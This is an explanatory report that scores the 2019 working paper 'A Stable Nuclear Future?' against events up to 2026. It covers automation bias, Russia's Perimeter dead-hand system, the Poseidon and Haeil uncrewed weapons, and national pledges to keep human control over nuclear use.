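# "A Stable Nuclear Future?" (2019): how its forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons have held up

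## What the 2019 paper argued and how it can be scored

"A Stable Nuclear Future? The Impact of Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence" is a working paper published in December 2019 by three American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green. It examines how nuclear deterrence changes when machines take over tasks that people used to do. It covers nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold nuclear use; the aircraft, submarines and missiles that carry the weapons; and conventional forces, whose autonomous systems might push a crisis towards nuclear war. An autonomous system performs a task on its own, with or without human supervision. The paper leaves open whether automation would on balance make nuclear war less likely, but it makes narrower claims about which states would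 automate what and how people would behave around the machines. Those claims can be checked against the seven years of events up to December 2026.

### Origin, reception and the authors' later posts

Horowitz was then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where he now works again. Scharre worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Velez-Green had also worked. A Future of Life Institute podcast introduced Scharre as a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy official. The Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department programme for social science, funded the work. Horowitz (2020) credited Minerva with providing access to "key stakeholders" as well as funding. He did so in slides, also titled *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, for academics who work with US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force.

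Each author had already worked on part of the subject. Velez-Green had argued in 2016 that the nuclear mission must keep its human crews, Scharre had written that year on the operational risks of autonomous weapons, and Horowitz had a forthcoming article on AI and crisis stability. Horowitz also presented the argument under the same title in a talk at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Sullivan summarised the talk in *NTI Seminar*.

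The paper came out during a dispute. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, reported for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had called in August 2019 for an AI "dead hand" that could launch a retaliatory strike. That December, Field (2019), in *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems*, described the new paper as a comprehensive analysis of existing automation and of what riskier kinds might do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites the paper once for the value of AI in early warning and once for the shortage of data to train such a system.

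Two of the authors then went into government. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022, according to his CV at the University of Pennsylvania (2024), and ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. From July 2023 until August 2024, as DefenseScoop reported, he was the first deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, credits him with a key part in overhauling Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Velez-Green performed the duties of under secretary for policy from January to April 2025. He then became chief of staff and senior counselor to the under secretary, and served as principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to the Department of War's *Alexander Velez-Green*, his official biography. (The Defense Department now uses that name.)

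These posts complicate the scoring because several of the paper's expectations concern American behaviour, and two of the people who predicted American restraint were later in a position to bring it about. Horowitz worked at the Defense Department when it published its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, though he may have had no part in it. American restraint is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than Russian or Chinese restraint would be.

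### Second strike and the always-never dilemma

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States secure it by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on trucks, so that no counterforce strike (an attack meant to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before they can be used) could destroy them all. If both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains by going first. The result is nuclear stability, in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Many writers call this strategic stability. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, use that term for a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. War remains possible, because stability only means that a war should not start unless somebody deliberately chooses it, as Horowitz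 (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

Organisations that manage nuclear weapons face what the political scientist Scott Sagan called the always-never dilemma. They must always be ready to launch at a moment's notice, and they must never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. Sagan considered it effectively impossible to do both. Automation can help with one demand at the expense of the other, as an example in the 2019 paper shows. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other. The authors think leaders were comfortable with this partly because computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. But Russian missiles reportedly also revert to their American targets if they launch without a flight plan, so the same software would turn an accidental launch into an attack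 on the United States.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Horowitz gave the example of people treating an algorithm that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 95% of the time, in the Texas National Security Review's 2026 interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

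In the paper's best-known case, the operator resisted the bias. In 1983 Oko, the satellite system in the Soviet Union's early warning network (the satellites, radars and operators that detect an incoming missile attack), reported five American missile launches. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the computer rated its confidence at the highest level. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even, had "a funny feeling", and correctly reported a malfunction. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" draws the design lesson that a screen reading "flash", which is what the satellites had detected, would have left the interpretation to Petrov. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the case is better evidence that a machine can be wrong while reporting high confidence than that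 a war was minutes away.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 are closer to a demonstration. Early in the Iraq war, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times, people had the final authority to fire and accepted incorrect information from the automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army has since trained Patriot operators on such scenarios.

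Experiments, unlike the accidents, can compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't. In flight-simulator studies that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, some participants had a very reliable but imperfect aid and others had none. Those without the aid did better on a monitoring task. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments. Flying a simulated plane is very different from working at a missile-warning post, but the results show that an aid can make people worse at a job even when it is nearly always right.

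People also make the opposite mistake and refuse to rely on a machine that outperforms them, which "A Stable Nuclear Future?" calls a trust gap. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people still preferred human forecasters after watching an algorithm beat them, and that they lost faith in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. The military evidence is thinner. In one survey, troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred aircraft with pilots aboard to drones, but other military personnel disputed that the finding matched what happens in the field. A trust gap could also raise the risk of a nuclear accident. Horowitz argues that faster processing by AI might give leaders time to recognise a false warning, and a military that trusts the technology too little would be less likely to catch the error.

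### The central argument

"A Stable Nuclear Future?" starts its argument from what it calls brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to do very well in the conditions their designers planned for but sometimes fail badly outside them. In 2007, for instance, a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line.

Nearly all the conditions in a nuclear crisis are unfamiliar. Suppose a state wants a decision support system (software that gathers, interprets or recommends, and leaves the decision to people) to warn it of a coming first strike. Programmers who write the rules by hand may not know the signs of such an attack, and software that learns from data has no real attacks to learn from. An adversary preparing to attack can also look much like one preparing to retaliate. Years of good performance in peacetime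 would reveal little about how the system would handle these problems, and might lull leaders into trusting it more. Horowitz qualified this argument in the 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, noting that human operators also train on simulated attacks, so the system should be compared with the people it would replace.

A government weighing automation therefore faces a risk it cannot measure. How much of that risk it would accept depends on whether it is more afraid of acting on a false alarm or of missing a real attack. A state confident that it could retaliate after being hit can afford to treat an ambiguous warning as a false alarm, so it gains little from extra speed. A state that might lose its whole arsenal has more to fear from missing a real attack. It therefore has more reason to automate its warning, to put weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out longer, or to shorten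 the steps to launch. The main historical precedent in "A Stable Nuclear Future?" is the Soviet Union's semi-automated Perimeter system. For the future, Horowitz singled out North Korea, as a newer nuclear power with weak conventional forces and a fear of losing its leadership to a sudden strike.

The argument is clear but hard to test. Nobody outside a government can observe how secure its leaders feel, and inferring their fear from the automation is circular. North Korea also has a repressive regime, which Horowitz treated as a separate factor in 2026 because autocrats distrust their own soldiers and may want fewer of them between an order and a launch. The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to the same countries. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz conceded that one could argue only the United States has a reliable second strike, which would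 put nearly every other nuclear power in the risky group. He also named a danger the theory doesn't cover, in which many small uses of AI, each fairly good, interact in ways nobody tracks.

### Nine expectations

The authors did not number their forecasts. These nine paraphrase claims from different parts of the paper.

1. Cautious bureaucracies will be slow to put machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules) into nuclear operations. The authors thought that knowledge of automation bias would probably put most states off automating warning and command further. They also expected automation to "creep" in as states modernised, which leaves a lot of room between the two.
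2. States that fear for their second strike will take more risks with automation.
3. The United States will keep crews on its nuclear platforms, and others may not. An uninhabited platform, one with no crew on board, has real attractions: crews of the B-2 bomber had flown for at most 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft had managed 80. But there is nobody aboard to step in if the radio link fails or a hacker takes over. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo was one sign that other states might weigh this differently.
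4. Well-used automation could cut false alarms and buy leaders time, by sorting sensor data faster than people can.
5. A human in the loop is no cure-all. The phrase describes an arrangement in which a machine cannot complete an action without a person's positive decision. The Patriot crews were in the loop.
6. Automated nuclear threats will be hard to make believable. In the game of chicken a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it go. A government that hands retaliation to software has no easy way of showing that it has done so.
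7. AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike feasible, but fear of one may cause dangerous hedging. An attacker would have to find and hit every mobile launcher and submarine at nearly the same time, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. A government that wrongly believed in the threat might still raise its alert level or hand launch authority to commanders in the field.
8. Faster war and conventional advantages may push the losing side towards nuclear use, unless the technology spreads and levels the field.
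9. Autonomous weapons and cyber tools could cause escalation nobody intended. It might be accidental (a malfunction or error), inadvertent (a deliberate act that unknowingly crosses a red line) or catalytic (a third party's provocation, for example by hacking one side's drone and attacking the other with it).

### Four verdicts

An expectation is borne out if public evidence shows that it has happened and no evidence of similar weight points the other way. It is partly borne out if only half of it has happened, or if the outcome fits but probably for a different reason. It is contradicted if events went against it. It cannot yet be judged if the conditions it depends on have not arisen, or if the evidence is secret. Secrecy affects nearly all nine expectations, so each verdict also needs a note on how certain it is.

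The paper's wording makes a verdict of "contradicted" hard to reach, because it gives no probabilities or dates and relies heavily on "may" and "could". However many years pass without autonomous weapons causing unintended escalation, only proof that they cannot cause it would refute the claim that they could. Expectation 8 is even harder to contradict, because its "unless" also covers the opposite outcome. Other expectations are easier to test. A crewless American nuclear bomber would contradict the first half of expectation 3, and a demonstrated ability to track every Russian or Chinese missile submarine would seriously weaken expectation 7. For the "could" claims, the fairest test is whether the mechanism has appeared in practice, with a verdict of "cannot yet be judged" if it has not. This rule favours the paper, so a high score should be read with that in mind. Horowitz knew how to write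 forecasts that others could score, as the Department of War's official biography, *Michael C. Horowitz*, lists geopolitical forecasting methodology among his fields, but this paper was designed to map risks rather than to be scored.

The technology has also changed since 2019. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" used "autonomous systems" mostly to mean software that follows hand-written rules, with machine learning as a newer addition. It did not discuss large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which Horowitz names in his opening lines in 2026. The omission matters little for early warning, since he thinks a chatbot trained on internet text will not help anyone spot a missile launch sooner. It matters more for decision support, where a language model can summarise intelligence or draft options for a commander. If officers defer too readily to such a model, that still counts in favour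 of expectation 5, because the paper described the same human error.

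## Which states automated their nuclear forces

### Perimeter

Perimeter, the 2019 paper's main precedent, is a Soviet system from the 1980s often called the "dead hand". Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. According to the former Soviet officials whose interviews Horowitz and his co-authors used, leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. It would then work in steps:

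1. Sensors watched for the light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they registered one, the system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff, the military's central command.
3. It waited for an order to halt, for a preset time of somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If no order came, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in an underground bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
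5. Those officers would fire communication rockets, which would fly across the country and beam launch codes down to missiles in hardened silos.

Accounts conflict on how much of this existed. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said the Soviet Union investigated and perhaps developed a dead hand but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Other former officials said the system was active but were vague about how much it did by itself. Horowitz's descriptions of the last step also differ. In the 2019 paper, the duty officers launch the rockets, while in Horowitz's 2026 article on strategic stability, the system fires them. This matters because an officer can refuse to launch.

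The Soviets kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, so it could not deter them. Former Soviet officers explained that Perimeter, the most notorious case of nuclear automation, was meant to slow down their own leaders' decisions. A leader facing an ambiguous warning might feel he had to use his missiles before he lost them. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he was dead. But Depp and Scharre (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that an accident could then more easily lead to nuclear war.

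Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand," probably still works. Depp and Scharre cite Russian statements that it was "combat ready" in 2011 and had been "improved" by 2018, though nobody has said publicly how. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, taunted Donald Trump on social media with a reminder of the dead hand, and Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response, but the exchange revealed nothing new about the system.

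The Soviet reason for secrecy also makes the 2019 forecasts harder to judge. If a dead hand is meant to reassure a state's own leaders, they don't need to announce it. A state that copied Perimeter today could also keep it secret, so a lack of public evidence for a Chinese or North Korean version is only weak evidence that none exists.

### AI in warning and command

The United States had a similar but more limited system than Perimeter. From 1968, the Strategic Air Command Control System transmitted emergency orders to forces in the field. A person had to start it, but it could finish sending the message after an attack had destroyed the command centres. Machines have carried launch orders for decades, but how much they contribute to the decision to launch could now change.

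Strategic Command has been openly interested in AI for that purpose. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that it was developing AI-enabled tools to help leaders decide in complex situations with little time, but that AI must never make the decisions for them. Progress seems to have been modest. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear project they mentioned was AI for the cybersecurity of command networks. Scharre co-wrote the 2019 paper, so he is not a neutral judge of its forecasts.

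The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes more activity. It reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, who assumed that AI was already part of some components of nuclear command and control. They listed eight possible uses, from harmless ones such as research on ageing warheads and predictive maintenance to dangerous ones such as advising the president and automating launch. The list doesn't show which of these the United States has adopted. Both accounts could be right if AI is used in maintenance and network security but not in missile warning.

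AI can still influence nuclear decisions from outside the command system. Depp and Scharre noted in 2024 that the American military already used AI to process satellite images and drone video, and presumed that AI would also support the intelligence analysis behind decisions about nuclear use. A president could then see intelligence that AI had filtered, even though nobody had decided to put AI into nuclear command. This is close to the "creep" that the 2019 paper expected, and it is hard to spot because each step is part of some other programme. There will be many more such steps because the United States is also replacing much of its nuclear command network, as part of a modernisation that will help push nuclear spending to nearly $1 trillion over ten years.

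China is a better test of the theory because its officials had more to fear. The 2019 paper drew on work by the analyst Lora Saalman, who found that Chinese officials doubted they could detect a sudden, stealthy attack on their nuclear forces. Their first worry was missing a real attack, whereas American officials worried first about false alarms. Since then China has built much of what it lacked. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe warning satellites, large radars, hundreds of new missile silos and exercises in launching on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that an alert could reach a Chinese command centre three to four minutes after an enemy launch.

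Launching on warning does not require AI, and the United States and Russia have both kept the option since the Cold War, so China's move toward it is weak evidence about whether fear leads to automation. The move does leave a Chinese officer less time to recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did. Most of the evidence for it comes from the United States, China's main rival, which has reasons to stress the threat.

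Horowitz and his co-authors thought China was investing heavily in AI decision support, partly to help troops recognise a disarming attack sooner. They suggested that users might trust such systems too much, because Chinese officials and military writers were enthusiastic about them. This is a guess about behaviour based on what people publish, but a Soviet case gives it some support. In the late Cold War the KGB built VRYAN, a computer program that tracked the balance of power with the United States and was supposed to warn when a pre-emptive strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to send it reports that fitted what the leadership already believed, and the program turned those beliefs into numbers for leaders who had mostly trained as engineers. VRYAN used no machine learning, yet it worsened the Soviet war scare of 1983. Modern software would have the same problem if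 the officers supplying its data were equally deferential.

North Korea is the only one of the four to have written the word "automatic" into law. Its September 2022 nuclear law says that if a hostile attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately". Some readers took this to mean a system like Perimeter, but the most likely reading is that it describes standing orders to commanders, made public to discourage an attack on Kim Jong Un. The same clause requires the strike to follow an operation plan decided in advance. Perimeter's sensors had to register an explosion, whereas "endangered" is a judgement that would be very hard to hand to a machine, especially in a country with no known missile-warning satellites. Britain also prepares for the loss of its leaders with orders given in advance: each prime minister writes letters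 for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. The North Korean law doesn't rule out an automated system, though, and the country has since held drills of a command system that it calls a "nuclear trigger" without explaining how it works.

"A Stable Nuclear Future?" predicted that cautious bureaucracies would be slow to put machine learning into nuclear operations, while automation gradually entered peripheral tasks. This forecast has partly held up. Both parts fit the United States (moderate confidence), but the reason for the slow adoption is less certain. The paper predicted that it would be concern about automation bias and immature technology. Scharre and Depp describe other priorities, while Horowitz, in 2026, named the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to American adoption, which is closer to the paper's argument. Secrecy leaves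 almost no evidence for judging the forecast in the other three countries. The forecast also exempted states that fear losing their ability to launch a second strike, so even a Chinese dead hand would not have counted against it.

### Poseidon, Haeil and the B-21

Weapons are easier to observe than command systems, because they need shipyards and test ranges. Removing the crew from a platform, such as a bomber or submarine, raises different concerns from using an uncrewed vehicle to carry the warhead from the platform to the target. Ballistic missiles have never had crews, and nobody objects, because launching one is already a decision to strike. An uncrewed bomber could go on patrol before anyone had made that decision, controlled only by a radio link and its own software. Links to drones have failed before. In 2011 the United States lost contact with an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan,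 and the aircraft ended up in Iranian hands. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets. Vladimir Putin announced a successful test on 29 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). He said a submarine had launched the torpedo and its reactor had run for a time, but he did not say how long the reactor ran or how far the torpedo travelled. Three days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, though Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) still called the torpedo "developmental".

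The programme is running late, and seven years after the 2019 paper Russia has tested Poseidon but not yet deployed it. The *Khabarovsk*, which can reportedly carry six Poseidons, should have entered service in 2020 but first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs (Nilsen, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, 2026). In July 2026 the head of the Russian navy said that the fleet already had a carrier for the weapon (RIA Novosti, *Носитель "Посейдона" уже есть в составе ВМФ, заявил главком*, 2026). He probably meant the *Belgorod*, an older submarine that has taken part in the tests. On the same day Putin told sailors that the weapon was in its final stages and moving towards combat duty (RIA Novosti, *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство*, 2026). Specialists whom *Izvestia* consulted that October expected the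 first Poseidons to go on duty before the end of the decade (Lenta.ru, *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане*, 2026).

Its degree of autonomy is unclear. A 2016 Russian article suggested it might use AI to evade submarine hunters. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst, expected it to take simple, fairly direct routes, because simple systems are reliable. Horowitz and his co-authors found no evidence in 2019 that it could choose its own target.

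They did see a danger in how slowly the weapon travels. At its reported top speed of 70 knots (nautical miles an hour), it would take about 41 hours to cover the most direct route from the Denmark Strait, west of Iceland, to New York, a distance of 2,900 nautical miles. The 4,000 nautical miles from Bear Island, on the edge of the Barents Sea, would take 57 hours. At half that speed, which would be quieter, the shorter trip would last almost three and a half days. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour. Two governments could therefore agree to stop a nuclear war on its first day and still have a warhead heading for New York on the second. Russia could build in a way to recall the weapon, but radio travels badly through seawater, and a recall channel could break or let a hacker in.

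North Korea has claimed something similar on a smaller scale. In March 2023 state media announced a test of Haeil, an underwater drone for nuclear attacks on ports and fleets, and said it had cruised for 59 hours. A second version, tested that April, supposedly covered 1,000 kilometres in 71 hours, an average of less than 8 knots. South Korea's military thought the first claim was exaggerated or possibly invented. North Korea announced another test in January 2024, but nobody outside the country has confirmed that Haeil works or that a nuclear warhead fits inside it.

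The American case is the B-21 bomber, which first flew in November 2023. The Air Force once described it as "optionally manned", and Depp and Scharre expected it to eventually be able to fly without a crew. Air Force generals have wanted people aboard for nuclear missions. Robin Rand, who led the nuclear bomber force in 2016, said he liked "the man in the loop" very much. In 2024, Depp and Scharre described Rand's view as a preference that other senior officers might share, but not official policy. Horowitz went further in 2026, writing that the United States had decided against an uncrewed nuclear version. Current plans point to a crew. In 2025 the Air Force was discussing whether the second seat should go to a pilot or a weapons officer.

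The forecast that the United States would keep crews on its nuclear platforms has held up so far. Confidence in this is high because a crewless nuclear bomber would be hard to hide for long. The second half of the forecast, that other states might not keep crews, has held up only partly. Poseidon and Haeil have no crews, but both appear to be one-way weapons, closer to missiles than to bombers. Horowitz called Poseidon "more a torpedo than a platform", but noted that in theory it could wait near an enemy coast for years. If Russia used it that way, the forecast would be fully right. In 2012, a Russian general suggested an uncrewed nuclear bomber for the 2040s.

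### Was fear the reason?

Russia and North Korea, which worry about American power, have the dead hand and the nuclear drones, and the United States has neither. This seems to fit the theory that states which fear for their second strike take more risks with automation, but Perimeter and Poseidon can't count as successful predictions. Perimeter dates from the 1980s, work on the *Khabarovsk* began in 2014, and Putin presented Poseidon in 2018. "A Stable Nuclear Future?" based its theory partly on these two systems. Only Haeil, the North Korean law and China's new warning network came after the paper.

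Putin has presented Poseidon as a response to America's missile shield and its withdrawal from the treaty that limited such defences, as well as to NATO's expansion, according to The Nightly's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says*. The missile-defence explanation is partly the same theory, because a shield matters most to a country that expects to retaliate with whatever missiles survive a first strike. But it explains the automation differently. A torpedo can avoid a missile shield with or without advanced software, and Poseidon has no crew for the same reason that other torpedoes have none. Russia may have accepted the risks of automation because they came with choosing a torpedo.

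Prestige probably explains some of the publicity around Poseidon and Haeil. Poseidon can only hit targets on or near the coast, so Horowitz and his co-authors thought it would add little to Russia's deterrent, which also has to threaten missile fields and command posts far inland. Yet Putin has boasted that it is more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's newest intercontinental missile. Haeil looks even more like a display, because its tests are unverified. Prestige cannot explain Perimeter, however, because Perimeter was secret.

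That leaves the rival explanation Horowitz raised in 2026, that autocrats distrust their own officers. Perimeter is evidence against it, because in an emergency the system gave extraordinary power to a few fairly junior officers, an odd choice for a leader who mistrusts them. Whether the North Korean law fits this explanation depends on what "automatic" means. If it means standing orders, Kim is relying on his commanders to carry them out when he can no longer check on them. If it means a machine, both explanations fit.

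A state that feels vulnerable can also respond in ways other than automating. China has responded most visibly by building more weapons. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 warheads by 2024. Horowitz has also suggested that Pakistan might be tempted to automate, but Pakistan has no publicly known counterpart to Perimeter or Poseidon. The evidence partly supports the theory, since the countries line up roughly as it predicts. Confidence is low because there are few of them, each has more than one possible motive, and the ones that matter most are the most secretive. In 2026, Horowitz still described it as an empirical question for the years ahead.

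### False alarms

The fourth expectation, the hopeful one, was that well-used automation could cut false alarms and give leaders more time. No public evidence shows that AI has done this. Showing it would require counts of false alarms from before and after a military introduced the new software, and some assurance that the software had not started missing real launches. Militaries rarely publish such numbers. One exception is a 1980 US Senate report, which recorded 3,703 routine alerts over eighteen months, nearly all of which operators dismissed quickly. Without similar modern figures, outsiders could not tell whether AI had made false alarms more or less common. The specialists who met in February 2026 thought that AI that merges data from early-warning sites might reduce false alarms, but might also make an accidental error more likely.

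The best-established protection against false alarms is to require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack, as the United States does. Petrov used much the same reasoning in 1983, when he noticed that the radars had not picked up any missiles and that five was a suspiciously small number for a first strike. Depp and Scharre suggested extending the rule to AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data. That would help against a flaw in one system, but less against flaws they share, such as mistakes in the simulated attacks on which both would have to train.

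This expectation cannot yet be judged. Secrecy makes it harder to judge than the other three, because the public would not find out about a false alarm that software correctly suppressed.

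## Promises of human control, and whether human control is enough

"A Stable Nuclear Future?" urged policymakers to increase human control over nuclear weapons, but it did not forecast that governments would promise to do so. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have since made such promises, which neither support nor contradict the paper's forecasts. The promises are relevant to its fifth expectation, that keeping a human in the loop would not solve every problem, because they rely on human control.

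### The pledges

A human "on the loop" can stop a machine but, unlike a human "in the loop", does not have to approve what it does. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what either phrase means for nuclear command, and their pledges vary a good deal. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Pledge | Key words | What it covers | Form |
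|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons, "regardless of any use of AI" in the systems around them | Defence AI strategy |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision, the information behind it and the carrying out of the order | Joint working paper |
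| US, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" for the same actions | The same, including decisions to stop using nuclear weapons | Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of government policy |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only | Statement by Biden and Xi |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | The carrying out of the order | Statute |
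| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general | White paper |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision only | Speech at a disarmament conference |

None of these promises is a treaty. The American statute has the firmest legal standing, but it states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human control, which is weaker than a ban. The American promise has at least lasted through a change of president. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

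China has preferred the narrower wording. In September 2024 it declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The declaration repeated the broad wording used by the United States, Britain and France. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on a sentence that covered only human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

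The UN General Assembly asked for more in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out AI that starts a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation. It passed on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour and 9 against, and every nuclear-weapon state abstained or opposed it, according to the Singapore think tank RSIS (2026). An earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

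The United States therefore opposed a resolution that overlapped heavily with its own promise. It may have objected to other parts of the resolution, such as the statement that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, or the invitation to governments to tell others how they keep their systems under control.

Russia has mostly acted alone. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint", but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said that human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under the strict oversight of the country's top leaders. This wording is vaguer than the American formula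 but compatible with it. The conference ended without consensus, so the national statements did not become a common text.

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's absence matters more because Horowitz singled out that country as likely to automate.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start official talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump also said he had received "a very positive response" about denuclearisation. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Wang spoke of a "relationship of strategic stability", but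 the Chinese phrase covers politics and trade as much as weapons.

In Washington that September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This step is less novel but may be more useful for reducing nuclear risk.

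The American and Chinese accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Neither this account nor Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version mentions military decisions or nuclear weapons. In the longer version, Trump names super intelligence, alongside farm products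 and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

Both accounts could be accurate, since official summaries leave things out. But the evidence that China accepted a rule about military AI in Shenzhen comes from one American official in a television interview. Even in Bessent's version, the strength of the rule depends mostly on what "major" and "involved" mean. An officer who glances at a machine's plan and approves it is involved. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, a gap noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The sentence China agreed with Biden in 2024 is still its clearest joint statement with the United States about AI and nuclear weapons.

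### What the pledges leave out

A promise that a human will make the launch decision does not restrict the machines that shape it. Software could still detect the attack, judge how serious it is and draft the president's options before a person decides. The American, British and French wording also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, which is closer to what "human in the loop" used to mean. The human in the loop of nuclear command has historically had to "verify and analyze the information" from the warning and communications systems and deal with faults, as well as decide on a launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. But no government has published a list of the actions it considers critical. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity on national positions and the meaning of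 the main terms.

The gap already matters in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped to interpret "vast data streams". This is hard to reconcile with Scharre and Depp's judgement, three months later, that nuclear AI was a lower priority at the Pentagon. But the commander was describing an "AI-first" workforce, and the data could just as easily concern logistics as missile warning.

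In some accounts of Perimeter, duty officers make the final decision. If that is right, a state could run a dead-hand system like it and still truthfully make a narrowly worded promise of human control over nuclear use. Russia's reference to oversight by its top leaders is harder to reconcile with a system meant to work after they are dead.

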